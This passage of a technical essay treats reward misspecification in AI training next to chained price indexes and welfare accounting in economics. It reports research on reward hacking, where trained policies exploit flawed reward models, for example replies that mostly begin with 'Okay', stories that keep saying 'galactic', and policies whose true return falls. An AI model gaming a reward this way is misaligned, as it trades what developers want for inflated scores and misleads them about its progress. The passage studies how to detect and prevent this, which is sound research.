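| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands for true return) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, while ORPO had the higher true return in three. Every worst case was negative, so the theory did not certify any of these policies as an improvement, although nearly all of them were. The reference policy has a worst-case gain of 0, which is better than any trained policy achieved on Max-Min's objective, so training with Max-Min evidently did not reach the maximum of that objective.

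Knowing more about the true reward helps. A variant called Linear Max-Min considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars. With the proxy's own features, its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the researchers instead used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee depends on having the right list of features.

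Unvisited pairs were a problem in practice too. ORPO's original discriminator received little training, and the resulting traffic policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in pairs that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved this share, and Max-Min reduced it to zero. In the tomato environment the shares were 0.025 per cent for ORPO and 0.001 per cent for Max-Min. The worst cases in the table exclude these pairs. If the standardised true reward in such pairs could be as low as −10,000, including them would lower the tomato worst case by a further 2.5 for ORPO and 0.1 for Max-Min.

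### Exact results for language models

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(R̃/λ), where R̃ is the answer's proxy reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this formula to calculate how much true reward is lost by training on the proxy instead. If the proxy overrates an answer by N, the answer's weight is too high by a factor of e^(N/λ), which grows very quickly as λ shrinks. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, and the proxy is correct except for one answer, which it overrates by 10. If the base model gives that answer once in ten thousand times, the best policy gives it 1.5 per cent of the time for λ = 2 and 69 per cent of the time for λ = 1.

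In the three-action example with a uniform base model, the results are as follows.

| λ | True return, trained on proxy | True return, trained on true reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.93 | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 2.98 | 0.96 |

In the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, only the factor grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. They describe the shortfall itself as growing this way, but it can't exceed the range of the true reward, and here it levels off at 1.

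They also prove that if n proxies have independent errors that average to zero, training on the mean of the proxies gives nearly the same true return as training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not remove errors that all the proxies share, which is a serious limitation because developers often build such reward models from the same base model. They did not test averaging on reward hacking, but an ensemble used as one of the baselines for Max-Min in RLHF raised the true return only from 15.97 to 16.12.

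A chi-squared limit restricts rare actions much more tightly than a KL limit does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that a fixed χ² budget lets an action with small probability δ rise to roughly √δ, whereas a fixed KL budget lets it rise to roughly 1/log(1/δ). With a budget of 1 and δ = 0.0001, the action can reach a probability of about 1 per cent under χ² and 16 per cent under KL. The χ² limit protects against a rare action that the proxy overrates, but it also holds back a rare action that is really good.

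Russo's main subject is success conditioning, in which a program keeps its successful runs and learns to imitate them. Developers often fine-tune language models in this way on their own best answers. Russo proves that it is the exact solution to a problem of maximising the predicted gain within a χ² limit, and that the data determine the size of the limit. If the criterion for success is only a proxy, then in each state

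(gain from imitating proxy successes) / (gain from imitating true successes) = √(Ĩ/I) · correlation.

Both gains are predicted gains in the true success rate. The correlation is between the actions' true and proxy advantages under the old policy. I is the variance of the chance of true success across actions, divided by the square of the mean chance, and it measures how much the choice of action affects that chance. Ĩ is the same quantity for the proxy.

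In the three-action example, the rewards can be treated as chances of success after dividing them by 3. Imitating true successes from the uniform policy gives (0, 0.6, 0.4) and raises the true return by 0.933. Imitating proxy successes gives (0, 0.4, 0.6) and raises it by 0.733. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.786, which equals the correlation because Ĩ and I are equal here. The second policy also has the highest guarantee under the sharper bound, because success conditioning multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success. All the variation in d′/d therefore follows the proxy, so χ² equals g² and the penalty is zero.

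For this kind of update in a single state, any positive correlation guarantees a gain in true return. With several states, a positive correlation between the advantages in every state is enough. This guarantee covers only one update. Under the new policy (0, 0.4, 0.6), the correlation is −1, and imitating proxy successes a second time lowers the true return from 2.4 to 2.31. A designer who repeats the procedure therefore has to measure the correlation again before each update.

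Success conditioning can also improve a policy extremely slowly. With two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one update from an even mix raises the success rate from 50 to only 50.005 per cent. A proxy that separates the actions more sharply has a larger Ĩ and can therefore do better than the true criterion. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, one of which reliably earns about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 and often land near 0 or 1. Learning is faster when only runs above a fairly high threshold count as successes. If the threshold is too high, only the volatile actions tend to pass it, and the true return falls.

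### Estimating the correlation

The designer can estimate g and χ² without the true reward, but not r. In theory, it is safe to assume too low a value for r, because the guarantee for a policy with a positive proxy gain rises with r. If the guarantee is positive at the assumed r, it is also positive at any higher r.

In the Max-Min experiments, a low value of r was not safe, because training never reached a positive guarantee. In the tomato environment, the reference policy's true return was 6.0. Training with r = 0.4 gave 8.2, but r = 0.1 gave 0.1 and r = 0.7 gave 0.2. In traffic, r = 0.3 gave −750, while r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 gave −1,034 and −1,337, both below the reference policy's −1,004. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, a badly chosen r had led to reward hacking, which the method was meant to prevent.

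The researchers chose r by trying several values and comparing their worst cases. This works without the true reward but doesn't estimate the correlation. A higher r makes the same policy's worst case look better, so the comparison tends to favour optimistic assumptions.

They suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward. If 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.786, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.85. In the three-action example, the guarantee for always taking *c* is positive whenever r is above 0.655, so it would stay positive throughout this interval, though at the lower end it would shrink from 0.267 to 0.08. But the usual interval assumes well-behaved data, and a small sample can easily miss a rare disaster. The estimate will also be too high if the labels come from people with the same blind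 spots as those who trained the proxy.

Anyone who can obtain such labels may do better to run the new policy and label a sample of its behaviour, which gives a direct estimate of its true return without needing r. For language models with a KL penalty, it may not even be necessary to run the new policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true gain from training on a proxy equals a covariance under the base model, so a developer can estimate it by scoring the base model's answers with both rewards. In their tests, which used one reward as both the proxy and the true reward, about a thousand answers per prompt were typically enough, though more were needed when the penalty was weak. The correlation bound is most useful when trying out the new policy would be dangerous, as with insulin doses, and no such formula is available.

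## Economic indexes whose weights change

The further apart two years are, the more goods have a price in only one of them. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, studied what British households bought from 2012 to 2019. In the typical product category, only 32 per cent of spending in the last month went on products households had also bought in the first month. Old weights also mislead for goods sold in both years, because people switch to whatever has become cheaper. Within a year, a price index with the first month's weights was about five percentage points above indexes that combine old and new weights.

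Statisticians therefore update the weights. A chained index compares each period with the next, using weights from those two periods only, and multiplies the results together. *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem* (Oulton, 2007) reports that the United States has chained its GDP figures since 1997 and that the European Union requires its members to do the same.

### Drift around a loop

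Suppose the household with W = x₁x₂ goes from (4, 4) to (1, 8) and back, and a statistician values each step at the prices where it starts. On the way out the prices are (1, 1), and the index is 9/8 = 1.125. On the way back they are (8, 1), and the index is 36/16 = 2.25. The chained index is 1.125 × 2.25 = 2.53, so consumption seems to have risen by 153 per cent, although the household has what it had at the start. Another round trip would multiply the index by 2.53 again. Economists call this chain drift. Valuing each step at the prices where it ends gives the reciprocal, 0.40, so consumption seems to have fallen by about 60 per cent.

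The Fisher index returns to its starting level. It is √(1.125 × 0.444) = 0.71 on the way out and √(2.25 × 0.889) = 1.41 on the way back, and the product is 1. This works for any two periods, because swapping them turns the Laspeyres index into the reciprocal of the original Paasche index and vice versa.

Longer loops can still cause drift. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, give an example in which a shop halves the price of one good for a single period and customers stock up:

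| Period | Prices | Quantities | Chained Fisher price index | Chained Laspeyres price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 100) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (5000, 100) | 0.698 | 0.955 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 100) | 0.979 | 1.872 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (10, 100) | 0.979 | 1.872 |

The jump in sales is large but realistic, since a half-price offer on a detergent in the Netherlands raised sales about a thousandfold. Spending is 110 in both the first and the last period, so the ratio of the two is 1. Dividing that ratio by the Fisher price index gives a quantity index of 1.021, a rise of 2 per cent even though nothing has changed between the two periods.

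The Törnqvist index, a close relative of the Fisher index, shows the cause most clearly. It weights the logarithm of each price change by the good's average share of spending in the two periods. The first good's share is 9 per cent before the sale, 96 per cent during it and 1 per cent just afterwards, while people use up their stocks. The price cut therefore gets a weight of 52.6 per cent and the equal price rise only 48.6 per cent, which leaves the index at 0.972. Demand recovers between periods 3 and 4, but prices do not change then, so the index does not return to 1.

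A formula that uses only data from the two periods it compares cannot both update its weights and close every loop. Suppose a price index of this kind closes every loop and equals 1 whenever prices are the same in both periods. Because it closes loops, we can make every comparison through one fixed reference period, so the index from period 1 to period 2 has the form g(p², x²)/g(p¹, x¹). This ratio must be 1 when the two price vectors are equal, whatever the quantities, so g cannot depend on quantities. Diewert and Shimizu add that if the units of measurement don't matter either, g must be a product of prices raised to fixed powers, which means the weights are constant.

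The proof assumes that prices and quantities can vary independently, but when a household chooses its purchases, the quantities depend on prices. For the household with W = x₁x₂, the Fisher indexes around longer loops also multiply to 1. For example, going from (4, 4) to (1, 8), then to (2, 9) and back to (4, 4) gives 0.707 × 1.5 × 0.943 = 1. The shoppers in the table don't fit this pattern because what they buy in a period differs from what they consume in it.

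### Drift in scanner data

A 2004 international manual recommended chaining superlative indexes such as Fisher's wherever detailed data were available. Diewert (2018) recounts in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* that shop checkout data later showed how badly these chained indexes could drift.

*Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes* (Ivancic, Diewert and Fox, 2009) uses 15 months of data from more than 100 Australian supermarkets. For toilet paper, the chained Fisher index rose by 0.4 per cent with quarterly data, but fell by 1.4 per cent with monthly data and by 20 per cent with weekly data. The weekly chained Laspeyres index rose by 11,855 per cent. In the published version (2011), the choice of time period changed the estimates for some products by almost 30 percentage points, even with a superlative index.

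The British data cover 178 product categories and more than 300 million transactions. A monthly chained Törnqvist price index fell by 16 per cent over the eight years, whereas an index without drift rose by 2.5 per cent. Dividing the same spending by the first index instead of the second would make consumption look 22 per cent higher. The chained index fell by more than half in ten categories.

The drift-free index uses a method called GEKS. To compare January with May, it makes the comparison through each month in the data and takes the geometric mean of the results. A chain of comparisons that returns to its starting month then shows no change, but the comparison between January and May depends on data from other months, so each new month of data changes the earlier results. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, has used the method for groceries since March 2026. It calculates the index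 over 25 months at a time and joins the results, which avoids revisions but lets a little drift back in.

### The Divisia index

For the household with W = x₁x₂, drift disappears as the steps get smaller. If it goes from (4, 4) to (1, 8) and back in a straight line, with two equal steps each way, the chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.70 instead of 2.53. With a hundred steps each way it ends at about 1.01. The limit is the Divisia index, which adds up the proportional changes in value at current prices:

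ln Q = ∫ p·dx / (p·x).

Along a smooth path, the chained Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes all approach this limit. Collecting supermarket data more often does not necessarily help, because a half-price offer is as large a jump in weekly data as in monthly data, and often larger.

The Divisia index is an integral along a path, so its value can depend on the path between two observations as well as on the observations themselves. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, shows that every two-period index formula corresponds to an integral of this kind along a particular path. Choosing a formula therefore amounts to assuming a path between the two observations.

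The integral is the same for every route between two points if and only if the weights p/(p·x) are the gradient of one fixed function, ln f(x). It then equals ln f at the end minus ln f at the start. Oulton, citing Hulten (1973) and others, reports that for consumers this requires stable and homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if a household with twice the money buys twice as much of everything at the same prices. The household with W = x₁x₂ has homothetic preferences, and its f is √(x₁x₂).

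Real households do not. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food, a regularity known since the nineteenth century as Engel's law. To see the effect on the index, let W = x₁(x₂ + 10), so that the second good is a luxury. Prices at each point are proportional to (x₂ + 10, x₁), which makes the household's bundle its best choice throughout. It makes a round trip in tiny steps:

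| Stretch | W | Divisia index multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) to (20, 5) | 150 → 300 | 2^0.75 = 1.68 |
| (20, 5) to (10, 20), keeping W level | 300 | 1 |
| (10, 20) to (5, 20) | 300 → 150 | 2^−0.6 = 0.66 |
| (5, 20) to (10, 5), keeping W level | 150 | 1 |

On the first stretch, the first good accounts for three quarters of spending, so doubling its quantity multiplies the index by 2^0.75. On the third stretch it accounts for three fifths, so halving its quantity divides the index by only 2^0.6. The index ends at 1.11, although tastes, prices and the bundle are the same as at the start.

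The index moves in the same direction as W at every moment of this trip, as the result for tiny changes in a chosen bundle guarantees. But the same proportional change in W moves the index by more on some stretches than on others, so the total change in the index can have the opposite sign from the total change in W. A household that stopped just before the end, with W slightly below 150, would be worse off than at the start even though its index would be about 1.11.

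### Incomes that change what people buy

One solution is the Allen index, which always returns to 1 on a round trip because it compares costs at fixed prices. But its size depends on which prices we fix. In the example, doubling W from 150 to 300 raises the cost by 62 per cent, from 200 to 324, at the first bundle's prices, (15, 10). At the prices for the bundle (5, 20), which are (30, 5), the cost rises by 50 per cent, from 250 to 374.

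*Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) shows how to approximate these costs without knowing W, using data on rich and poor households in each year. It assumes that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, apart from differences that observable characteristics explain. If so, the way inflation varies with income in a given year shows how much a conventional index needs correcting for a household that gets richer.

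In the United States, prices rose by about 875 per cent between 1955 and 2019 for the goods that the poorest households bought, and by about 700 per cent for those that the richest bought. Americans were poorer in 1955 and bought more necessities, which were relatively cheap then. A conventional index misses part of this advantage, so at 2019 prices it understates average real consumption in 1955 by 11.5 per cent and overstates growth since then. Correcting this lowers annual growth from 2.07 to 1.89 per cent. This difference of 0.18 percentage points is larger than the 0.11 points between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes over the same period.

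The correction can raise official growth figures as well as lower them, depending on the base year. At 1955 prices, the same data imply that a conventional index understates growth, because people became rich enough to buy luxuries just as luxuries became relatively cheap. The two results are compatible, as 62 and 50 per cent were in the example, but each growth rate needs to be reported with its base year.

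Inflation can also differ by income over much shorter periods. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2026) found that the prices of cheaper, lower-quality groceries in the UK rose fastest between 2021 and 2023.

### Comparing welfare when tastes change

A change of tastes makes the Divisia index depend on the path even if preferences are homothetic at every moment. Suppose a household initially ranks bundles by W = x₁x₂, faces prices of (1, 1) and has a budget of 8. By the end, it ranks bundles by x₁x₂⁸, the price of the second good has risen to 2, and the budget has risen 60 per cent to 12.8. The household spends half its budget on the second good under the old tastes and eight ninths under the new ones.

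If tastes change first, the price rise raises the household's cost of living by a factor of 2^(8/9) = 1.85, and real consumption falls by 14 per cent. If tastes change last, the factor is only 2^(1/2) = 1.41, and real consumption rises by 13 per cent. Both cases start and end with the same bundles and prices. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, argue that this happened on a large scale during the Covid-19 recession, when spending shifted towards sectors whose prices were rising, so real consumption depended partly on the order in which demand and supply changed.

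Baqaee and Burstein point out that the household's choices provide no evidence for directly comparing its welfare before and after its tastes change. People choose between bundles given their tastes, never between one bundle with the old tastes and another with the new. We could multiply the new utility function by a thousand without changing anything the household does.

They propose judging both situations by the final tastes, asking how much the household's original budget would have to change for someone with those tastes to find it as good as the present one. By this standard the household in the example has lost 14 per cent, whatever the order of events. The measure compares budgets, not the bundles people bought. So in the earlier example of changed tastes, where the budget rose from 8 to 9 at the same prices, it shows a gain of 12.5 per cent by either set of tastes, even though the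 old tastes rank the new bundle below the old one.

The case for using final tastes is that policy decisions made now affect people with the tastes they have now. Using final tastes is reasonable for deciding how much compensation a price rise calls for, but it leaves out any gain or loss from the change in tastes itself. If someone falls ill and starts to need an expensive medicine, the measure compares how well the old and new budgets would serve a sick person, but doesn't count the illness as a loss. A further change in tastes can also alter the measured growth between two past years.

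The choice of weights has a large effect on long-run figures. Between 1947 and 2014, US total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given inputs, rose by 60 per cent according to the usual chained measure. It would have risen by 78 per cent if industries had kept their 1947 shares, because industries with slow productivity growth, such as health care, have taken up a growing share of the economy. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that if higher incomes and changed tastes caused the whole shift, the rise that matters for welfare at final tastes was only 47 per cent. Their measure applies today's demand throughout, whereas a chained index weights the price changes of the 1950s by the demand of that decade. If people had shifted their spending only in response to relative prices, the chained figure would need no such correction.

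### National product and accounting prices

Consumption this year is also an incomplete guide to welfare if a country pays for it by running down its machines, forests or oil. Net national product adds net investment, which is negative for stocks that shrink:

NNP = p·C + q·I,

where C is the list of goods consumed, I the list of net changes in stocks, and p and q their prices. Martin Weitzman showed in 1976 how this sum for a single year can measure welfare over the whole future.

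Let u(C) be the utility of current consumption and ρ the rate at which society discounts future utility. Let V(K) be the total discounted utility from now on, starting from the stocks K. As time passes, V changes at the rate ρV − u(C), because future utility comes closer and current utility drops out of the total. It also changes at the rate ∇V·I, because the stocks change by I. The two rates must be equal, so

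ρV = u(C) + ∇V·I.

The left side is the constant level of utility that would be as good as the actual future. The right side is national product measured in utility, with investment valued at accounting prices given by the gradient of V. The accounting price of each capital stock is the amount that one more unit of it would add to V. V is a value function like V(s) in the policy improvement formula, with capital stocks as the state.

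In an economy that maximises V through perfect markets, market prices are proportional to the accounting prices. In 2000, Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler extended the approach to economies that are not optimal by defining V as the value of what the economy will actually do. Suppose a village's lake holds a stock K of 1,000 fish, and utility is the number of fish caught. The stock breeds at 6 per cent a year and the village catches 10 per cent, so the stock shrinks by 4 per cent a year. With a discount rate ρ = 0.04, the value of the future catch is V = 0.1K/(0.04 + 0.04) = 1.25K. The accounting price of a fish in the lake is 1.25, although its market price may be zero because nobody owns it.

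The village catches 100 fish a year, and the stock shrinks by 40. At the accounting price, net investment is −50 and national product is 50, so the actual future is only as good as 50 fish a year forever. At a market price of zero, national product would be 100 and would not reflect the shrinking stock. The village would do better to catch less, but the calculation holds even if it doesn't.

The equation also gives a test for improvement, because V rises exactly when ∇V·I is positive. The test needs complete accounts. *A Contribution to the Theory of Welfare Comparisons* (1999) explains that every source of future growth, including knowledge and the environment, has to appear among the stocks with a suitable price. Otherwise V can rise or fall for reasons the accounts leave out.

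Statisticians measure national product in money, so they need a price index to remove inflation. Weitzman assumed that current utility equals the market value of consumption. *A General Approach to Welfare Measurement through National Income Accounting* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2002) describes an earlier result by Asheim and Weitzman that does not need this assumption. Growth in real net national product still indicates a rise in welfare if the deflator is a Divisia price index of consumption goods only.

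To see why, let P and Q be the prices p and q after deflation, and y = P·C + Q·I. The Divisia consumption index makes C·dP zero, so changes in consumption prices alone do not move y. Let Λ be the utility of one unit of deflated money, so that ∇u = ΛP and ∇V = ΛQ. Differentiating the equation for ρV with respect to time then gives

dy/dt = (ρ − Λ′/Λ) Q·I,

where Λ′ is the rate of change of Λ. The term in brackets is the real interest rate. As long as it is positive, real NNP grows exactly when net investment is positive, and so exactly when V rises. An index that also removed changes in the prices of investment goods would discard information about how much those goods will add to future consumption.

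Asheim and Buchholz show that this link between growth and welfare does not require discounting at a constant rate. For example, it also holds for a society that ranks futures by the utility of the worst-off generation, provided that the society follows an efficient path. But the result covers only the direction of change at each moment. If real NNP rises in some years and falls in others, the same growth can correspond to different changes in V at different times, so a higher real NNP at the end does not guarantee a higher V.

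## Rewards that change during training

Statisticians update the weights in an index because the old ones no longer fit what people buy. AI developers also change the reward during training, for several different reasons:

- The policy starts to produce outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, so developers collect ratings of the new outputs and train the model again.
- Developers train on several objectives at once and adjust the weight on each as training proceeds.
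- They change their minds about what they want and revise the specification.
- The system changes what its users want, so the same people would now give different ratings.

Of these four changes, only retraining a reward model is meant to make the reward follow a fixed W more closely. Adjusting the weights on objectives selects a compromise between several aims, revising a specification replaces W, and influencing users changes the preferences that define W.

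### A cycle of measured gains

Suppose training moves from policy A to policy B, then to C, then back to A, using a new reward for each step.

| Step | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each step finds the best policy for the current reward, and the measured gains add up to 3. But training ends with the policy it started with, so W is unchanged. Chained price and quantity indexes can drift in the same way.

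This can happen even if every reward is accurate at the policy that training is leaving. Suppose actions A, B and C in a single state each help a different user, and W is the share of time that goes to the user who gets least, min(d_A, d_B, d_C). The reward for the first step is d_B. It supports W at A because both are 0 there and d_B is at least W everywhere else. Similarly, the second reward supports W at B and the third supports W at C. W is still 0 after every step, although an even mix of the three actions would raise it to 1/3.

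### Weights that belong to the new policy

The cycle is impossible if each reward supports W at the policy training has just reached. Let d₀, d₁, …, d_T be the successive policies, let W be concave, and let Rₜ be the reward used to compare dₜ₋₁ with dₜ. Suppose Rₜ gives the slope of W at dₜ, or one of its slopes if W has a kink there. Each step is then a new-weight test, and the tangent to W at dₜ gives the same lower bound as before:

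W(dₜ) − W(dₜ₋₁) ≥ Rₜ·(dₜ − dₜ₋₁).

The right side is the measured gain, so a positive measured gain is a real gain. If we add up the steps, the intermediate values of W cancel:

W(d_T) − W(d₀) ≥ sum of the measured gains.

The left side is zero around a loop, so the measured gains cannot all be positive. Their sum can still be negative, so the record may understate progress but cannot overstate it. In the example with three users, the weights that support W at B reward A or C, so the move from A to B gains nothing or loses 1 by those weights.

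If Rₜ instead gives the slope of W at the previous policy, as in an old-weight test, the measured gain is an upper bound on the real gain. This is why the gains in the three-user example could add up to 3 while W stayed at 0.

The sum is meaningful only if every reward is on the same scale as W. Separately trained reward models generally don't share a scale. If each one has the right trade-offs but an unknown scale, every positive measured gain still means that W has risen, which rules out a cycle, but the total gain over several rounds is unknown.

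### Checking a reward model on new outputs

If the true reward is linear, the correct weights are the same for every policy, and successive reward models differ only because their errors differ. Call a policy's proxy return minus its true return its overrating. Then

real gain = measured gain − (overrating of the new policy − overrating of the old policy).

In the three-action example, the proxy (0, 2, 3) overrates *c* by 1 and underrates *b* by 1. Switching from *b* to *c* gives a measured gain of 1 but a real gain of 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

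A reward model fitted to the old policy's outputs should have a small average error on them, but its error on the new policy's outputs may be large because training moves towards whatever the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the original outputs do not guarantee good results on the outputs that training produces. Before concluding that a new policy is better, developers should therefore collect ratings of the new policy's outputs, correct the reward model where its scores differ from those ratings, and score both policies with the corrected model. The corrected model also has to remain accurate on the old outputs, because the formula includes the overrating of both policies.

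This assumes that raters judge by W, that they use the same W in every round, and that they can see whatever matters in the new outputs. If confident wrong answers impress them, new ratings will confirm the reward model's error.

It also assumes that a W exists. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, an answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under a reference policy times e^(βw), where w is the answer's average chance of beating a sampled answer and β controls how far one round can move the policy. They prove that when preferences are cyclic and each policy supplies the samples for the next round, the policy can oscillate forever.

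For example, suppose raters prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each 90 per cent of the time, and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 10, a policy that nearly always answers A is followed by one that answers B about 98 per cent of the time, then one that mostly answers C, then one that mostly answers A again. Each new policy beats the previous one in about 87 per cent of comparisons. Every round uses new ratings of the current policy's own outputs, but no W could rank the three answers as the raters do. With β = 1, the policy settles at an even mix of the three. Chen and colleagues also derive general conditions for stability, and warn that even without cycles, repeated rounds can make the policy concentrate on very few answers.

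### Repeated rounds of human feedback

The usual experiment on over-optimisation replaces human raters with a "gold" reward model, so that researchers can measure the true return. In the best-known example, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the fall was less steep with larger reward models and more data. Those experiments kept the reward model fixed while the policy changed.

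*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether retraining the reward model solves the problem. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion replaced the raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

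Retraining greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats (a unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence) from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances by the fourth round. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

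The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. This fits the formula for the real gain, since a model that has seen only the newest outputs may misjudge older ones. But the pooled data set was also larger. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the total size constant, the results were only slightly better than with the newest data alone, so most of the benefit may have come from having more data.

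Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round. Better reward models in the third and fourth rounds did not undo the earlier damage, and the policy's average gold score did not rise above zero in either.

These experiments keep W fixed by using the same gold model to judge every round. Real raters may get tired, learn or change their minds. Four rounds with small models are also weak evidence of what a much more capable policy would exploit.

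Retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data. The policy may exploit an error in a way that produces feedback reinforcing it, which they call alignment collapse. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent W, and a larger reward model often helped.

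Their remedy adjusts each answer's score by the amount that retraining on it would change its reward. Retraining would lower the reward of an overrated answer, so the method lowers its score in advance. They tested this on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another language model as the rater. A third model then compared the results on 817 questions. When the correction used the simulated rater's preferences directly, the corrected version won 63 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. A real developer would have to estimate the correction, for example from the difference between two successive reward models. With that estimate, the corrected version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a small advantage.

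### Penalties that follow the policy

Developers can also correct a reward during training without retraining the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps each on counselling and creative writing. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent outputs and looked for patterns that the reward model seemed to reward. It could then propose a penalty for a pattern, and a judge model subtracted 0.5 from an output's reward for each penalised pattern it found.

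| Benchmark | Fixed reward: peak | Fixed reward: end | With penalties: peak | With penalties: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Under the fixed reward, the reward model's score kept rising while both benchmark scores fell from their peaks. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the gap was similar with a different judge (4.05 versus 3.59).

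Baldo and colleagues note that beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies begin that way. The harm from each such reply depends on how common the habit is, so W is not linear in d, and no fixed reward for single replies can fully express it. A penalty that is added when the habit spreads is a rough version of the gradient rewards for concave objectives. The method drops a penalty once no sampled output triggers it, so in principle the policy could cycle, with a habit disappearing, losing its penalty and returning.

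They also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, adding about 15,000 pairs of answers to the original set of about 30,000. Each new pair consisted of a high-scoring answer without any penalised habit and an answer with at least one. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on the test set had barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, so this standard check did not reveal that the policy could still exploit it. The experiment did not fully test retraining on human feedback, because the penalties and the old reward model had determined which answer in each new pair counted as better.

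### Asking for more information before each step

Karwowski and colleagues describe in an appendix how a designer could refine a reward only when necessary. The method needs an oracle, such as a panel of experts, that can supply a better proxy and a smaller bound on its angle to the true reward. Before each step of steepest ascent, the designer applies the angle criterion. If the step passes, the designer updates the policy. Otherwise the designer asks the oracle for a better proxy and tries again.

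In the three-action example, the proxy (0, 2, 3) with a bound of 38 degrees allows the move from the uniform policy to (0, 0.4, 0.6), but not the next one towards *c*. Suppose the oracle now supplies the proxy (0, 2.8, 2.2) with a bound of 10 degrees, and its actual angle to the true reward is about 7 degrees. The best direction is now towards *b*. The proxy gain per unit of distance is 0.42, above the threshold of 0.36, so the policy moves to *b*. Over the two moves, the true return rises from 1.67 to 2.4 and then to 3.

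No step can lower the true return, so training cannot circle back to an earlier policy through real losses that were measured as gains. The researchers prove that the method ends at the best policy for the true reward if the oracle's bounds are correct and eventually shrink to zero. They leave practical development mostly to future work. In large problems, valid bounds would be hard to obtain because ordinary ratings do not supply them.

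### Several objectives and revised specifications

A designer who wants answers to be both accurate and brief has to weight the two aims. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts such weights during training. One version uses the hypervolume, which measures how fully the policies found so far cover the range of possible compromises, and another uses gradients. The paper reports better results across the objectives than fixed weights gave, in fewer training steps.

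The paper argues for changing the weights because fixed weights cannot reach compromises that lie in a dent in the set of achievable returns. If every policy is available, there are no dents, because the returns are linear in d and the feasible set is convex. Dents can appear when a neural network can represent only some policies. Even without dents, fixed weights tend to select corners, so a designer who wants a compromise between two corners may have to adjust the weights or mix policies.

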